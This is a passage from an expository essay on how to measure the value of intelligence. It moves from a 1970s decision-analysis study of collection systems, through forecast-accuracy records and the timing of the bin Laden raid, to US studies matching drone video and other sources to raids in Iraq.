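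The analysts then answered again as if they had lost the intelligence from one collection system, called system A. The expected cost rose to about $200 million, so system A was worth about $40 million for this one problem. Kelly and colleagues warned that they had used best estimates and illustrative figures, and that the conclusions should not be considered fully valid until official estimates and actual costs replaced them.

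### How much the odds matter

At a third workshop, Jack Thomas, a retired Air Force general on the staff of the Director of Central Intelligence, said he thought analysts could judge whether intelligence would reach the right conclusion, but he was less sure they could judge the odds of a major Soviet effort. In response, the team recalculated the value of four collection systems at different odds. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

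| System | 5% chance of a major effort | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 110 | 150 | 180 | 220 | 250 | 290 |
| C | 70 | 90 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 150 |
| D | 140 | 190 | 230 | 280 | 330 | 370 |

Raising the probability of a major effort elevenfold, from 5 to 55 percent, only doubles or nearly triples the value of each system. The four systems always rank in the same order, which is reassuring for anyone dividing up a budget, though they would still need to know what each system costs.

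The figures in each row rise in a nearly straight line. If the lines continued to the left, system D would be worth about $120 million and system B about $90 million even if the Soviets were certain not to make a major effort. About half of the two systems' value at 15 percent must therefore come from cases without a major effort. Part of that value may come from avoiding false alarms. The DIA analysts also thought that the Soviets could field more new weapons through their ordinary programmes than the firm had assumed.

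The straight lines also show a weakness. For the commander, perfect information becomes less valuable as the chance of attack rises above her threshold, because she would order the alert anyway. Similarly, US planners who thought a new Soviet missile more likely than not might start countermeasures without waiting for a warning, which would make the warning worth less. The figures in the table never fall as the missile becomes more likely, as one would expect if the team assumed that the planners would react the same way at any probability.

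### Which decisions to count

Such a model first needs a list of the primary decisions that the intelligence could affect. Kelly and colleagues thought that intelligence influenced hundreds of decisions at many levels of government and that nobody could know all the relevant ones in advance. Even the people asking for intelligence do not always say what they want it for. At the third workshop, someone recalled having to go back and ask the National Security Council staff why they wanted information on Laos and what decisions, if any, they planned to make.

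Leaving a decision out of the analysis usually makes intelligence look less valuable than it is. Information never has negative value for a single decision, so each omission either changes nothing or lowers the total. If the commander's infallible informant also warns a neighbouring base with the same costs, he is worth 16, but an analyst who doesn't know about the second base will report 8. Decisions about what to collect next are the easiest to forget. A report that helps an agency decide where to point its cameras may be worth a good deal even if no general reads it.

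Leaving out an *option* can instead make information look more valuable than it is. Suppose the commander could also pay 5 a night for permanent shelters that prevent all damage. Without the informant she would build them, so her cost would be 5 instead of 10. With him her cost is still 2, so he is worth 3 to her instead of 8. One of the DIA analysts similarly asked why the model considered only changes to the bomber force and not buying more Polaris missiles, which were launched from submarines and would not have been affected by an anti-aircraft missile. Kelly and colleagues agreed that a working model would have to include such alternatives. Leaving out the passage of time can also inflate the figure, since information often goes stale before anyone uses it.

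The bias makes a useful shortcut unreliable: rejecting any collection plan that costs more than perfect information would be worth. *Decision Theory Research* (Kelly and Peterson, 1975), the firm's final report to the agency, estimated that perfect information for a Cyprus evacuation would have justified spending at most $360,000 on extra collection. But that limit covers only the evacuation. If the same collection would also have helped the State Department decide how to handle Greece and Turkey, the true limit was higher, and a plan costing $500,000 might have been well worth the money.

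### Why the diagrams grow so quickly

The obvious remedy, adding the missing decisions, makes the work grow very fast. Analysts draw these problems as trees, and each yes-or-no question doubles the number of paths through the tree. Five questions give 32 paths, and ten give 1,024. Each path needs a value. If every answer can depend on all the answers before it, the tree also needs up to 31 probabilities for five questions and 1,023 for ten. An expert who supplied one probability a minute would need about 17 hours for the ten-question tree.

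One way to prune the tree is to find points where what comes next depends only on a summary of what has happened so far. Planners deciding on countermeasures, for example, may care how good the new missile is but not how the Soviets developed it. In an example from Kelly and colleagues, this cut the number of endpoints from 1,728 to 18. The method works only if the summary captures everything that matters later.

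Rice (1974), in *The Economics of Decision Making*, found another way to reduce the work. He was a doctoral student of Ronald Howard at Stanford, and the same agency paid for part of his research. He studied problems in which the decision-maker sets a quantity, such as a number of aircraft, and the loss grows with the square of the error. Normally an analyst has to describe every result a new source might produce and how each would change all the probabilities. Rice showed that in these problems the value of the source depends only on how sharply the loss grows and how far the source is likely to move the best estimate.

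Suppose a planner wants one jammer for every Soviet missile battery and loses $1,000 times the square of any shortfall or excess. His best estimate is 500 batteries, and he expects new photographs to change it to either 450 or 550, with equal chances. If he orders 500 jammers without seeing the photographs, his expected loss is higher by $1,000 × 50², or $2.5 million, in either case. The photographs are therefore worth $2.5 million. If they could change his estimate by only 25, they would be worth a quarter as much.

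For other problems the rule is an approximation. It works better for choices of how much to buy than for choices between two options like the commander's, where a shift that doesn't cross her threshold is worth nothing.

### Probabilities and error rates

The workshop analysts agreed with confidence on probabilities about capability, such as whether a determined Soviet effort would succeed or how well the missile would work against a B-52 bomber. They found it much harder to agree on intent, because whether the Soviets would try depended on choices in Moscow. Kelly and colleagues also noticed that technical analysts could settle on a single number more easily than senior officials, who kept the policy consequences in mind. A number that the senior officials agreed on might therefore be partly negotiated.

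Error rates were harder to supply, because the model needed them both with and without system A. The 85 percent figure at least described the collection that the analysts worked with every day, but the second figure described an intelligence service that had never existed, so nobody had a record to check it against. The entire $40 million value of system A depends on the difference between the two figures. The analysts were also judging their own work.

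Other work by the firm shows how badly such judgments can go wrong. In early 1974 its staff helped DIA analysts produce weekly forecasts of the chance of a general North Vietnamese offensive within 90 days. For each piece of evidence, the analysts gave a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if an offensive were coming divided by the probability of seeing it if one were not. (A warning's hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate is a ratio of this kind.) A chart showed them how each ratio changed the overall odds. In a similar experiment at another agency, analysts did not see the resulting odds, and some gave ratios that raised the odds of the hypothesis when they meant to lower them.

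The analysts' answers also had to be connected to the budget. Most people who allocate money think in terms of programme funding, so someone has to work out how a funding cut affects the error rates. An earlier study had shown that even experts on a collection system struggled to express changes in its technical performance in dollars. The DIA analysts' general view was that a 10 percent cut would do proportionally much more harm than a 20 percent increase would do good.

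### Whether anyone will act on the report

The value-of-information formula assumes that whoever receives a message will respond to it perfectly. The officials who received the Yugoslavia estimate in 1990 did nothing with it, and in the missile case the decisions were years away and would be made by people the firm's clients could not control. The team therefore treated later decisions as uncertain events. They assigned probabilities to what the Pentagon might do once convinced, such as running an orderly equipment programme or only revising its tactics, rather than assuming it would choose the best countermeasure.

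The estimated value of intelligence depends on how people respond to it. The commander's informant, with 80 percent hits and 10 percent false alarms, is worth 4.6 to her if she always acts on his warnings, but 2.3 if she acts on only half of them, picked at random. If analysts expect officials to overreact to false alarms, the model can give a source a negative value, which the standard formula never allows.

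Treating decisions as events also simplifies the tree. Instead of working out every choice a future official might face and what he would know by then, analysts can assign a rough probability to what he will do. Kelly and colleagues valued this most for the distant part of a problem, which nobody can picture in detail. They also expected it to introduce errors, because it relies on a general impression of a complicated process. They left open how well it would work in practice and thought the best approach would combine it with other ways of simplifying the tree.

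Rex Brown, who co-wrote the study, took a stronger position in *Heresy in Decision Analysis* (1978). He argued that attempts to model later decisions in the standard way often failed and had seriously damaged much of the field's work. He also reported that simpler models, including the study's, had worked on many real decisions.

The standard formula measures what a source could be worth to a consumer who used it well, and the alternative measures what it is worth to the officials actually in office. A source with a stubborn consumer would score high on the first and low on the second. Someone who saw only the second figure might cut the source when it would be better to change how officials used it. Calculating both would be useful because the difference between them is the value lost through bad use.

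### Putting money on national outcomes

Intelligence costs money, so comparing its costs with its benefits requires putting the benefits in dollars too. For the missile, part of this was ordinary budgeting, since a contractor can estimate how much more a crash programme costs than an orderly one. The rest required putting a price on the bomber force's reduced ability to destroy the targets on its list. Kelly and colleagues suggested relating this loss to the cost of maintaining the force or of replacing the bombers that the new missile would shoot down. That gives the cost of restoring the lost capability, but doesn't establish whether the capability is worth restoring. An official who thought that half the bombers would deter the Soviets equally well would put a much lower price on the warning.

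The firm ran into the same problem when it compared three negotiating positions toward an oil-producing country in the Middle East: no agreement, a moderate one and a maximum one. The analysts put a dollar value on every outcome, including oil supplies, goodwill among allies and the feelings of Israel's American supporters. The moderate agreement came out best, but the maximum agreement would have done so if oil had mattered twice as much relative to the other outcomes. No intelligence about the country could have settled how much oil should matter, and in a value-of-information model the value of every source depends on judgments of that kind.

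Timing was another difficulty. Donald Showers, a retired admiral at the third workshop, pointed out that some collection systems cost money now but produce nothing for two or three years. Others must be ready for threats that will not appear for years. Kelly and colleagues had no settled way to account for timing and listed it as future work.

### Sources that overlap

The $40 million for system A is what the United States would lose by giving up that system while keeping all the others. This is the right figure for a decision about system A alone, but adding up such figures for several systems can give a badly misleading total.

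Suppose the commander hires a second informant with the same 80 percent hit rate and 10 percent false-alarm rate, whose mistakes are independent of the first's. If only one warns her, the chance of attack is about 16 percent, below her threshold of 20 percent, so she should order an alert only when both do. Over 1,000 nights she orders 73 alerts and suffers 36 surprise attacks, at an average cost of 5.06 a night. The pair is worth 4.94 a night, only 0.34 more than one informant alone.

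If she values each informant by what she would lose without him, each is worth 0.34, so she might reasonably dismiss either one. But if she dismissed both because each seemed nearly worthless, she would lose 4.94 a night.

The error can also go the other way. An informant who is right 65 percent of the time, whether or not an attack is coming, is worth nothing to her on his own. When two such informants both warn her, the chance of attack is 28 percent, so she should order an alert, and the pair is worth about 1.2. She would lose the full 1.2 by dismissing either one, so pricing each by what she would lose without him would count the same 1.2 twice.

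Agencies have the same problem across subjects. A sensor bought to watch for a new missile may also pick up a new submarine. At the first workshop, participants drew up a table of how extra spending in one promising area of intelligence would benefit the others, and they thought adding up these benefits gave a more realistic total. This requires still more judgments, since someone has to estimate each area's effect on every other.

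### Where error rates could come from now

The 1974 team relied on judgment because they had no record of how often intelligence was right. The firm had already begun to show that an agency could keep such a record by training a division of DIA analysts to give numerical probabilities and then collecting 18 months of data. Kelly and Peterson reported a very high correlation between the analysts' estimates and what happened.

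The best public record comes from Canada. Alan Barnes ran the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes strategic assessments for the Canadian government. He gave his analysts standard phrases with assigned probabilities, such as 10 percent for "very unlikely" and 90 percent for "almost certain". As his co-author David Mandel explained in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, the division left the numbers out of its finished reports but kept them, and Barnes tracked what happened afterwards.

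Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored the results for March 2005 to December 2011. Of the 3,881 judgments they began with, about 60 percent were unconditional forecasts, and the rest were explanations or conditional forecasts. They excluded 372 of the 2,315 unconditional forecasts that had no number because the wording was too vague, usually "could" or "might", 381 that had no clear outcome, and 48 for other reasons. That left 1,514, or about two thirds.

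In 94 percent of these, the analysts had put the probability on the correct side of 50 percent. Finley's tornadoes were rare, but the study's figures imply that either about 40 or about 60 percent of the events these analysts forecast happened. A forecaster who always gave the more common answer would have been right about 60 percent of the time, so the analysts clearly had skill.

A record like this comes close to giving the inputs to the formula for the value of information, which are how often each message arrives and how often the event then follows. The public data set *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2026) contains the probability and the outcome for each forecast. Anyone could use it to estimate what the forecasts would have been worth to a consumer with a given decision threshold.

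The record also shows that the analysts were underconfident, meaning that their probabilities were too close to 50 percent. Mandel and Barnes made each probability more extreme, so that 25 percent became 10 and 75 became 90. This cut the typical gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. If the commander took a forecast of 25 percent at face value, she would order an alert at a cost of 20, although the adjusted probability of 10 percent implies an expected loss of only about 10.

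The correction is dangerous for some consumers because it turns 10 percent into zero. Someone who ought to act on a one-in-a-thousand chance should not accept that zero. Mandel and Barnes also advised other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the correction.

Few agencies could do so. In *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) noted that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy. Some of the reasons are institutional, but many practitioners also believe that accuracy cannot be tracked. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) examined the usual objections in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*.

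One objection is that a probabilistic forecast can never be simply right or wrong. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that forecasts can be tested in groups, even though a single one can't be. The same answer applies to the word "unlikely" in the Yugoslavia estimate. Another objection is that every intelligence question is unique. They reply that this is why agencies need records. If the same questions kept coming up, an agency could use the past frequency of the event instead of an analyst's judgment.

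Vague wording is a smaller obstacle than it seems because it can be converted into probabilities. US estimates use seven standard phrases for likelihood, and an agency could give each one a default number, such as 65 percent for "likely". For older reports, several readers can independently judge what probability a phrase conveys, and a scorer can average their judgments. Paul Lehner and colleagues did this in 2012 and compared the averages with what happened. Friedman and Zeckhauser, however, think the method takes too much labour to use widely.

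Friedman and Zeckhauser also dispute that tracking would take too much work. Abbot Smith, a CIA official, had reckoned that scoring nearly twenty years of national estimates would mean checking at least 25,000 judgments. Friedman and Zeckhauser say that four people, each checking one judgment a day, could keep up with that rate. With weekends and holidays off, it would take five people, still a small staff.

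They accept that nobody can ever score some statements, especially those about what a foreign leader wants or thinks. They also want agencies to record the date, importance and subject of each forecast. For a model like the 1974 one, the date matters as much as the probability, because a correct warning is worth very little if it arrives after the missile.

Even a complete record of this kind would not supply the 85 percent. It would cover only events that somebody had thought to forecast, but the worst failure in the missile model is a development that no analyst notices. Its scores would also measure the performance of analysts, not sensors. To learn from records what system A adds, an agency would have to give its product to some analysts, withhold it from others and compare their scores.

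For rare events, that comparison would take far too long. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a detection rate of 85 percent from one of 75 percent takes about 250 cases with the sensor and 250 without it. The Soviet Union never had that many new anti-aircraft missiles to detect. An agency would have to pool many kinds of question, and the resulting average might not hold for missiles.

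Records are more useful for testing the people who supply the estimates. An agency could ask its analysts for probabilities on hundreds of questions that will have clear answers within a year, then check how often the events they called 85 percent likely happened. The results would help it judge the same analysts' estimates when they say they are 85 percent sure of detecting a missile. The 1974 team had to accept that figure without such a check.

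## Deciding whether to wait and what to collect next

In the autumn of 2010, intelligence officials told President Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama asked them to look for other ways to learn who lived there. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, some of the intelligence they then collected was valuable, but none of it conclusively identified the occupants. Obama ordered a raid the following spring anyway.

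The formula for the value of information covers a choice like this, but it leaves out the harm that waiting can do. Free information that arrives at once can't hurt a consumer who knows how far to trust it, but waiting a month for it can, because the occupants might notice that someone is watching and leave.

### How likely, and how likely to change

Obama's advisers gave very different estimates of the chance that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. The leader of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95 percent, and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60. Most of the others said about 80. A "red team" assigned to question the evidence said 30 or 40. Obama complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion" and settled on about fifty-fifty.

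In an earlier paper, *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2013), Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the advisers had mixed up likelihood and responsiveness. Likelihood is the probability that bin Laden was there. Responsiveness is how far that probability might move if the agencies gathered more information within a given time.

When a choice has to be made today, a range of probabilities can be treated as a single number. If one urn has 40 red marbles in 100, another has 80, and nobody can tell them apart, the chance of drawing red is 60 percent. Anyone who acts on a lower figure is giving the first urn too much weight. Weighting the estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound equally gives an average of 69 percent. Friedman and Zeckhauser would have given the red team's estimate less weight because the team had orders to be sceptical,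 which raises the average further. Obama's estimate of fifty-fifty gave the doubters more weight than either average does.

Averaging is right only if the advisers have all seen the same evidence, as Morell said they had. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5 percent chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30 percent. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40 percent. If they pooled what they knew, both estimates would rise, to about 84 percent by Bayes' theorem if the two clues are independent.

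Responsiveness matters when the consumer can wait. A 50 percent estimate based on months of study and one based on nothing call for the same choice today, but the second will probably change as soon as somebody looks into the question. The labels that US analysts attach to their judgments, "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, mostly describe the evidence behind an estimate, which isn't enough for a president to decide whether to wait. By April 2011, analysts might have had only low or moderate confidence about the compound and still expected to learn nothing more in time for it to be useful. Estimates of the chance of war between the United States and China by 2030 rest largely on speculation, but another six months of study would hardly change them.

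### When waiting pays

Friedman and Zeckhauser describe three forecasts that analysts might have given Obama in April 2011. All three start with a 70 percent chance that bin Laden is in the Abbottabad compound, but they differ in what the analysts may believe a month later.

| Forecast | Possible estimates in a month |
|---|---|
| Little to learn | 60, 70 or 80 percent, all equally likely |
| Something to learn | 0 (5 percent chance), 50 (20 percent chance) or 80 (75 percent chance) |
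| Possibly decisive | 0 (15 percent chance), 70 (50 percent chance) or 100 (35 percent chance) |

In each row the possible estimates average 70 percent, as they must, because analysts who expected their estimate to rise should have raised it already. Analysts can use this rule to check their reasoning.

To see when waiting is worthwhile, suppose, using invented figures, that a successful raid is worth 100, a raid on the wrong house is worth −100 and leaving the compound alone is worth 0. The decision threshold is then a 50 percent chance of success. At a 70 percent chance, a raid today is worth 40 (70 percent of 100, less 30 percent of 100).

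If there is little to learn, waiting adds nothing, because the president would order the raid at 60, 70 or 80 percent. If there is something to learn, he has a 5 percent chance of discovering that it is the wrong house. That would save him 100, so it adds 5 on average. The fall to 50 percent adds nothing because it only brings him to his threshold for ordering the raid. The possibly decisive collection adds 15, all from the 15 percent chance of calling off a mistaken raid. The 35 percent chance of proving that bin Laden is there adds nothing, because the president would have ordered the raid anyway.

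Now suppose the occupants, whoever they are, might leave during the month, and that the president could then do nothing.

| Forecast | Raid now | Wait, no chance they leave | Wait, 10% chance | Wait, 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little to learn | 40 | 40 | 36 | 32 |
| Something to learn | 40 | 45 | 40.5 | 36 |
| Possibly decisive | 40 | 55 | 49.5 | 44 |

With a 10 percent chance that they leave, waiting is barely worthwhile if there is something to learn. At 20 percent, it is worthwhile only for the collection that might be decisive, and above about 27 percent it is never worthwhile.

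Whether to wait also depends on the stakes. If a mistaken raid meant a loss of 200, the threshold would rise to 67 percent and a raid today would be worth only 10. Waiting would then be better than raiding today under all three forecasts, even with a 20 percent chance of losing the occupants. The president would be so close to his threshold that a drop in probability from 70 to 60 percent would change his decision.

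The ranking of the three forecasts does not depend on the stakes. Each is a garbled version, in Blackwell's sense, of the one below it, so no president could gain more from the first than from the second, or from the second than from the third.

A president can also reconsider every day. *When Is Information Sufficient for Action?* (Atkinson, Kress and Lange, 2016) studies that version of the problem. A terrorist is hiding in one of several places while tips about his location arrive at random times. After each tip the searcher either raids a place or waits for another tip, and the attack may happen while he waits. With two hiding places, the best rule is to raid the likelier one once its probability passes a threshold. More reliable informants raise the threshold, because the next tip is worth more, and a more damaging or more imminent attack lowers it. With more than two places, no single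 threshold works.

Under their model, it is sometimes best to act on almost no information. Suppose two houses are equally likely to be the right one, tips are right 80 percent of the time, and tips arrive four times as fast as attacks. Raiding the wrong house costs 1 and an attack costs 2. Raiding either house at once has an expected cost of 0.5. Waiting for one tip has an expected cost of 0.56. There is a 20 percent chance that the attack comes first, which adds 0.4, and an 80 percent chance that a tip comes first, which adds 0.16 because one tip in five is wrong. The searcher should therefore pick a house at random and raid it immediately. If an attack cost only 1, waiting would have an expected cost of 0.36 and he should wait.

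### What officials did, and what they say they would do

Friedman and Zeckhauser think responsiveness explains the timing of the bin Laden raid. In their view, it was the only major element of the uncertainty that changed between the autumn, when there was more to collect, and the spring, when the agencies had exhausted the feasible methods. But they also say the chance of losing the occupants was growing. Either change could have been enough to prompt the raid, and the public record does not show how much each mattered.

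They contrast this with al-Kibar, a site in Syria where US intelligence found a nuclear reactor under construction in 2007. Analysts were more certain about it than they ever were about Abbottabad, but President George W. Bush chose not to strike. The reactor was years from producing material for a weapon, so waiting carried little risk, and the agencies could still learn more. Israel bombed it later that year. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, recalls telling Bush that he had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme because he could not find its other parts. By his account, Bush said that his policy required an imminent threat. This example is weaker because the reason Hayden reports concerns the evidence they already had, though more time might have changed the estimate.

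Friedman and Zeckhauser also ran an experiment with 223 officers and civilian officials at the National War College. Each read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. The researchers randomly varied what the analysts in each story said about the probability, the evidence, how much they disagreed and whether more study could change their estimate substantially. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that decision-makers should gather more information first.

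| | Analysts disagree | Analysts largely agree |
|---|---|---|
| More study could change the estimate | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| More study would not change it much | 5.0 | 4.3 |

The officials clearly used the information about responsiveness, which affected their willingness to delay at least twice as much as it affected their other ratings. But when the analysts disagreed, officials still wanted to wait, even though waiting would teach them little. The urn argument implies that disagreement is no reason to delay if more study won't settle it. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest, more charitably, that the officials were following a sensible two-step rule. Ratings of one-paragraph scenarios can't show how long the same people would delay a real rescue.

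Analysts would also have to forecast how much their own estimates might change. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political predictions and said how much each might change with more study. They consistently distinguished this from the quality of their evidence, and thought, for example, that their views on whether Congress would pass gun control were especially unlikely to change. They answered only once, so the experiment could not show whether their estimates would have changed as much as they expected.

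### Scoring reports when nobody can see the decision

A collection manager, who decides where to point satellites and what to ask informants, can use the same reasoning if he knows which decision the intelligence will inform. In a Cold War example from the CIA's *Value for Information*, reducing the average error in locating Soviet missile launch sites below about 1,500 feet was worth nothing to the United States, given the forces expected in 1970, whichever side struck first. Even very cheap collection to reduce the error further would have been wasted unless the mix of forces changed.

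The person choosing what to collect usually doesn't know which decision the intelligence will inform. Smith, Scherer and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative Approaches to Representing the Value of Information within the Intelligence Cycle*, find that none of the existing measures fits national security. Information theory deals with transmission, and information economics with market prices. Decision analysis comes closer, but officials have trouble agreeing on how to value their objectives, and it is hard to find out how they used a report or to separate its effect from other influences. They propose supplementing decision value with metrics of a report's effect near the end of the intelligence cycle, the sequence that runs from a request for information through collection and analysis to delivery.

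Smith's (2013) doctoral dissertation, *Stepping Back from the Trees to See the Forest*, proposed two ways of computing such a score. The first treats reports as a network, like academic papers that cite each other, and values each report by its position. Google's PageRank does this with web pages, ranking a page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. The second measures how a piece of information changes a network that analysts are studying, such as a map of who talks to whom. Analysts remove one link, recalculate whatever they are measuring, and take the change as the link's impact.

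Suppose intercepted calls connect four suspects in a chain, A to B, B to C and C to D. Analysts want to know who the go-betweens are. A common measure, betweenness, counts how many of the shortest routes between other people pass through each person. B and C score 2, and A and D score 0. A new intercept shows that A also calls D, so the chain becomes a ring and all four score 0.5. The new intercept has a large impact because no one stands out as a go-between any more, but it has no decision value if the police were planning to arrest all four anyway.

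The citation-based score is less closely tied to decisions. An alarming report that other analysts keep citing will rank highly whether or not it is accurate. A secret report that only the president sees will have no citations, even if it decides the outcome of a war.

### A tanker off Somalia

In *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* (2021), Robinson, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, looks for the new argument that would most change a conclusion. He draws an analysis as a network in which an arrow from one claim to another means that the first counts against the second. A claim stands if nothing counts against it, or if other claims defeat every claim against it. He scores a new piece of evidence by adding it to the network and measuring how much the conclusions change.

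Robinson's example is the *Aegean II*, a chemical tanker that changed course suddenly off Somalia in August 2020 amid reports that armed men had seized it. Either pirates or the local police had taken it. The men reportedly wore police uniforms, and local media said the police had seized the ship. Both reports counted against piracy, and Robinson gave each a 65 percent chance of being true. Somalia's history of piracy counted weakly against the police explanation, so he gave that objection a 50 percent chance of holding. He chose the numbers arbitrarily, for demonstration.

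The piracy explanation survives only if both police reports are false and the objection to the police explanation holds, which has a probability of 6 percent (0.35 × 0.35 × 0.5). The police explanation survives if the objection fails and at least one police report is true, which has a probability of 44 percent. There is a 50 percent probability that neither survives.

Robinson then compares two pieces of evidence that a collector might look for, each with a 50 percent chance of being true. He scores each explanation with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *x* ln(*x*/*y*) + (1 − *x*) ln((1 − *x*)/(1 − *y*)), where *x* is the explanation's new probability and *y* is its old one, and adds the two scores. The table gives his scores and the probabilities that follow from his numbers.

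| New evidence | Pirates | Police | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 44% | |
| Against the police explanation | 9% | 22% | 0.1126 |
| Against the media report | 12% | 38% | 0.0291 |

Evidence against the police explanation scores nearly four times as much. Robinson prefers this score to one that rewards certainty, because analysts trying to become more certain would tend to collect support for the explanation they already favoured.

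He also tried a simpler version in which every claim either stands or falls, but it is too coarse to be much use here. He gives evidence against the police explanation a score of 1, but by his own rules the score should be 0, because the history of piracy has already defeated that explanation.

Even the better version of the score leaves out the chance of finding the evidence. The ship went free on 21 August, and the port authority reported that police had boarded it for an inspection while it was adrift and waiting for technical help. So the evidence with the highest score was probably not there to find. The forecasts Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend avoid this problem because they weight each possible finding by its probability.

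Robinson also leaves out the consumer's choice. Suppose a naval commander would send a warship against pirates but not against the police. If sending one costs little compared with losing a tanker, she would send it whether the chance of piracy was 6 percent or 12, so neither piece of evidence would be worth anything to her. She could not safely use these percentages anyway, because they are the chances that each explanation survives the argument. The chances for the two explanations add up to only 50 percent, although Robinson allows for no third.

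Robinson says that analysts should weigh the score against the cost and risk of collecting, for example by sending a team to the ship or the port. He leaves the method to future work, and it is hard to see how to compare a score of 0.1126 with the danger to a boarding party. He also scores existing evidence by removing it. This gives the history of piracy an infinite value, because the piracy explanation would always be ruled out without it, and an infinite value can't be used in a budget.

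Frankel and Kamenica (2019) work out which measures of information are valid, meaning that they equal the value of news in some decision problem. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is valid, but it measures the value of news to a forecaster whose pay depends on the logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened. A naval commander has a different problem, so the divergence can rank evidence differently than she would. Frankel and Kamenica also prove that payments based on valid measures are the only ones that never give anyone a reason to delay revealing information. An agency that used an invalid measure to reward sources for changing analysts' minds might therefore encourage them to hold reports back.

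Scores like these are safer for rejecting collection plans than for ranking them. A plan can't change the consumer's choice if nothing it could find would move any probability she cares about. To rank the remaining plans, the collector needs a rough idea of her threshold, the probability at which she would act. He can ask for that without knowing what else she intends to do. If she would act at 20 percent and the estimate is 60, he can ignore any plan that could only move the estimate to 40 or 80, even if that would change the analysis a lot.

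## Matching intelligence records to the results of raids and patrols

The analysts who estimated the value of system A in 1973 had to guess how much worse their warnings would be without it. By 2006, US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan were producing records that could replace some of that guesswork, including logs of where drone cameras pointed and ground units' reports of attacks and raids. The Defense Department hired consultants to match the camera logs to the ground reports and find out which kinds of intelligence had helped.

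Matching intelligence records to the results of raids and patrols is a form of operations research, which uses data and mathematics to improve how an organisation does its job. The Defense Science Board's *Operations Research Applications for Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance (ISR)* (2009), a review by a panel that advises the Pentagon, traces the name to Britain in 1938. Exercises had shown that the new coastal radar was falling short, and A. P. Rowe, who ran a research station, proposed studying how the radar worked in operation rather than how it was engineered.

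Nearly all the public information about the American studies comes from two of the men who led them. In *Assessing the Value of Intelligence*, Whitlock and Strickland summarise five of about 100 classified studies that their teams completed over seven years. Strickland had co-founded Edge Consulting, the firm that studied the raids, and both men were partners at IBM when an IBM research centre published the summaries.

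### How many Predators to buy

In 2006 the Air Force had seven Predator systems and an approved plan for 21. The Predator is a drone that sends back live video, and each system had four aircraft so that one could always be in the air. Units in Iraq and Afghanistan kept asking for more hours of video per day, and officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted to know how much was enough. Tom Behling, a deputy under secretary for intelligence, asked the consultants to find out.

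The Predator flies slowly, so the team guessed that spreading the aircraft over more bases, closer to the targets, would leave more time for filming. To test this, an engineer with access to a video archive extracted the telemetry, which recorded each camera's position and aim over time. The team compared it with the reports in which units logged insurgent attacks and their own operations. After cleaning millions of records, they found that the guess was wrong, because the targets were not where extra bases would help.

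The records also showed that a Predator system delivered far less than the 24 hours of video a day that planners throughout the Pentagon had assumed. The team at first suspected an error in the data, but the cause was a limit in the ground equipment. The team then modelled the effect of changing that equipment and some of the Air Force's target priorities, and found that 13 to 17 systems could meet the increased demand. To match the work of 21 systems, each system would have to do nearly a quarter more if there were 17, and about 60 percent more if there were 13.

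The study found a cheaper way to supply video but did not measure what the video was worth. The model took the requested hours as given, so its answer was too high if units asked for more than they could use. The team also came to doubt that hours were the right measure. Whitlock and Strickland, in *Empirically Based Intelligence Management*, a companion report, note that one request for ten hours differs from two requests for five hours each over the same period. One aircraft can watch one house for ten hours, but watching two houses at the same time takes two aircraft.

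The answer was out of date almost immediately. Special operations forces asked for the equivalent of 30 Predator systems for themselves alone.

### Which sources led to the raids

The request came from the task force hunting members of al-Qaeda in Iraq. Meeting it would have taken the whole planned fleet and nine more systems for a single mission, at a time when the under secretary's office wanted no more than 21 systems in all. That office and two others in the Pentagon paid for a study of what intelligence contributed to the raids.

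The team started in late January 2007 with a classified catalogue of the time, place and result of each of the task force's raids. It matched 2,500 of these raids to the records of 13 intelligence capabilities. The records included intercepted communications, satellite images, radar tracks, captured documents, more than 50,000 interrogation reports and camera telemetry recorded about every five seconds. The catalogue also noted what had prompted each raid, which is the closest thing to a record of the decision to raid. These notes were too sketchy to support findings, so the team used them only to form hypotheses and relied on matches of place, time and name.

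To match by place, they plotted every location in the intelligence records and drew a 100-metre circle around each one and around each raid's objective. A source counted as a match if the circles met. Sensors often misplace a target slightly, and some objectives were compounds instead of single houses, so the team repeated the test with circles of up to 500 metres.

This worked for what the task force called "fixing" a target (keeping him under watch) and "finishing" him (raiding the place where he was). It gave less information about "finding" him, which meant identifying whom to pursue and roughly where he was. To study finding, the team extracted the names and locations that detainees had given. If a raid captured a man called Abu Muhammad, for example, they wanted to know which source had supplied his location, which had identified him and which had done so earliest. They also visited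 the task force, watched it allocate its drones each day and interviewed its commander and staff.

In May 2007 the team ranked the capabilities by their contribution to finding, fixing and finishing. Drone video ranked first in all three. Reconnaissance satellites and radar that detects moving vehicles made only modest contributions.

The radar result was the bigger surprise. This kind of radar had tracked columns of Iraqi armour in the 1991 Gulf War, and some officials wanted to base the whole collection effort on it, with video as a supplement. But it shows a vehicle as a dot and cannot reliably tell a car from a truck. The task force was looking for particular men in civilian clothes, and a camera that stayed on a house for hours could help give it the confidence it needed that it had the right ones.

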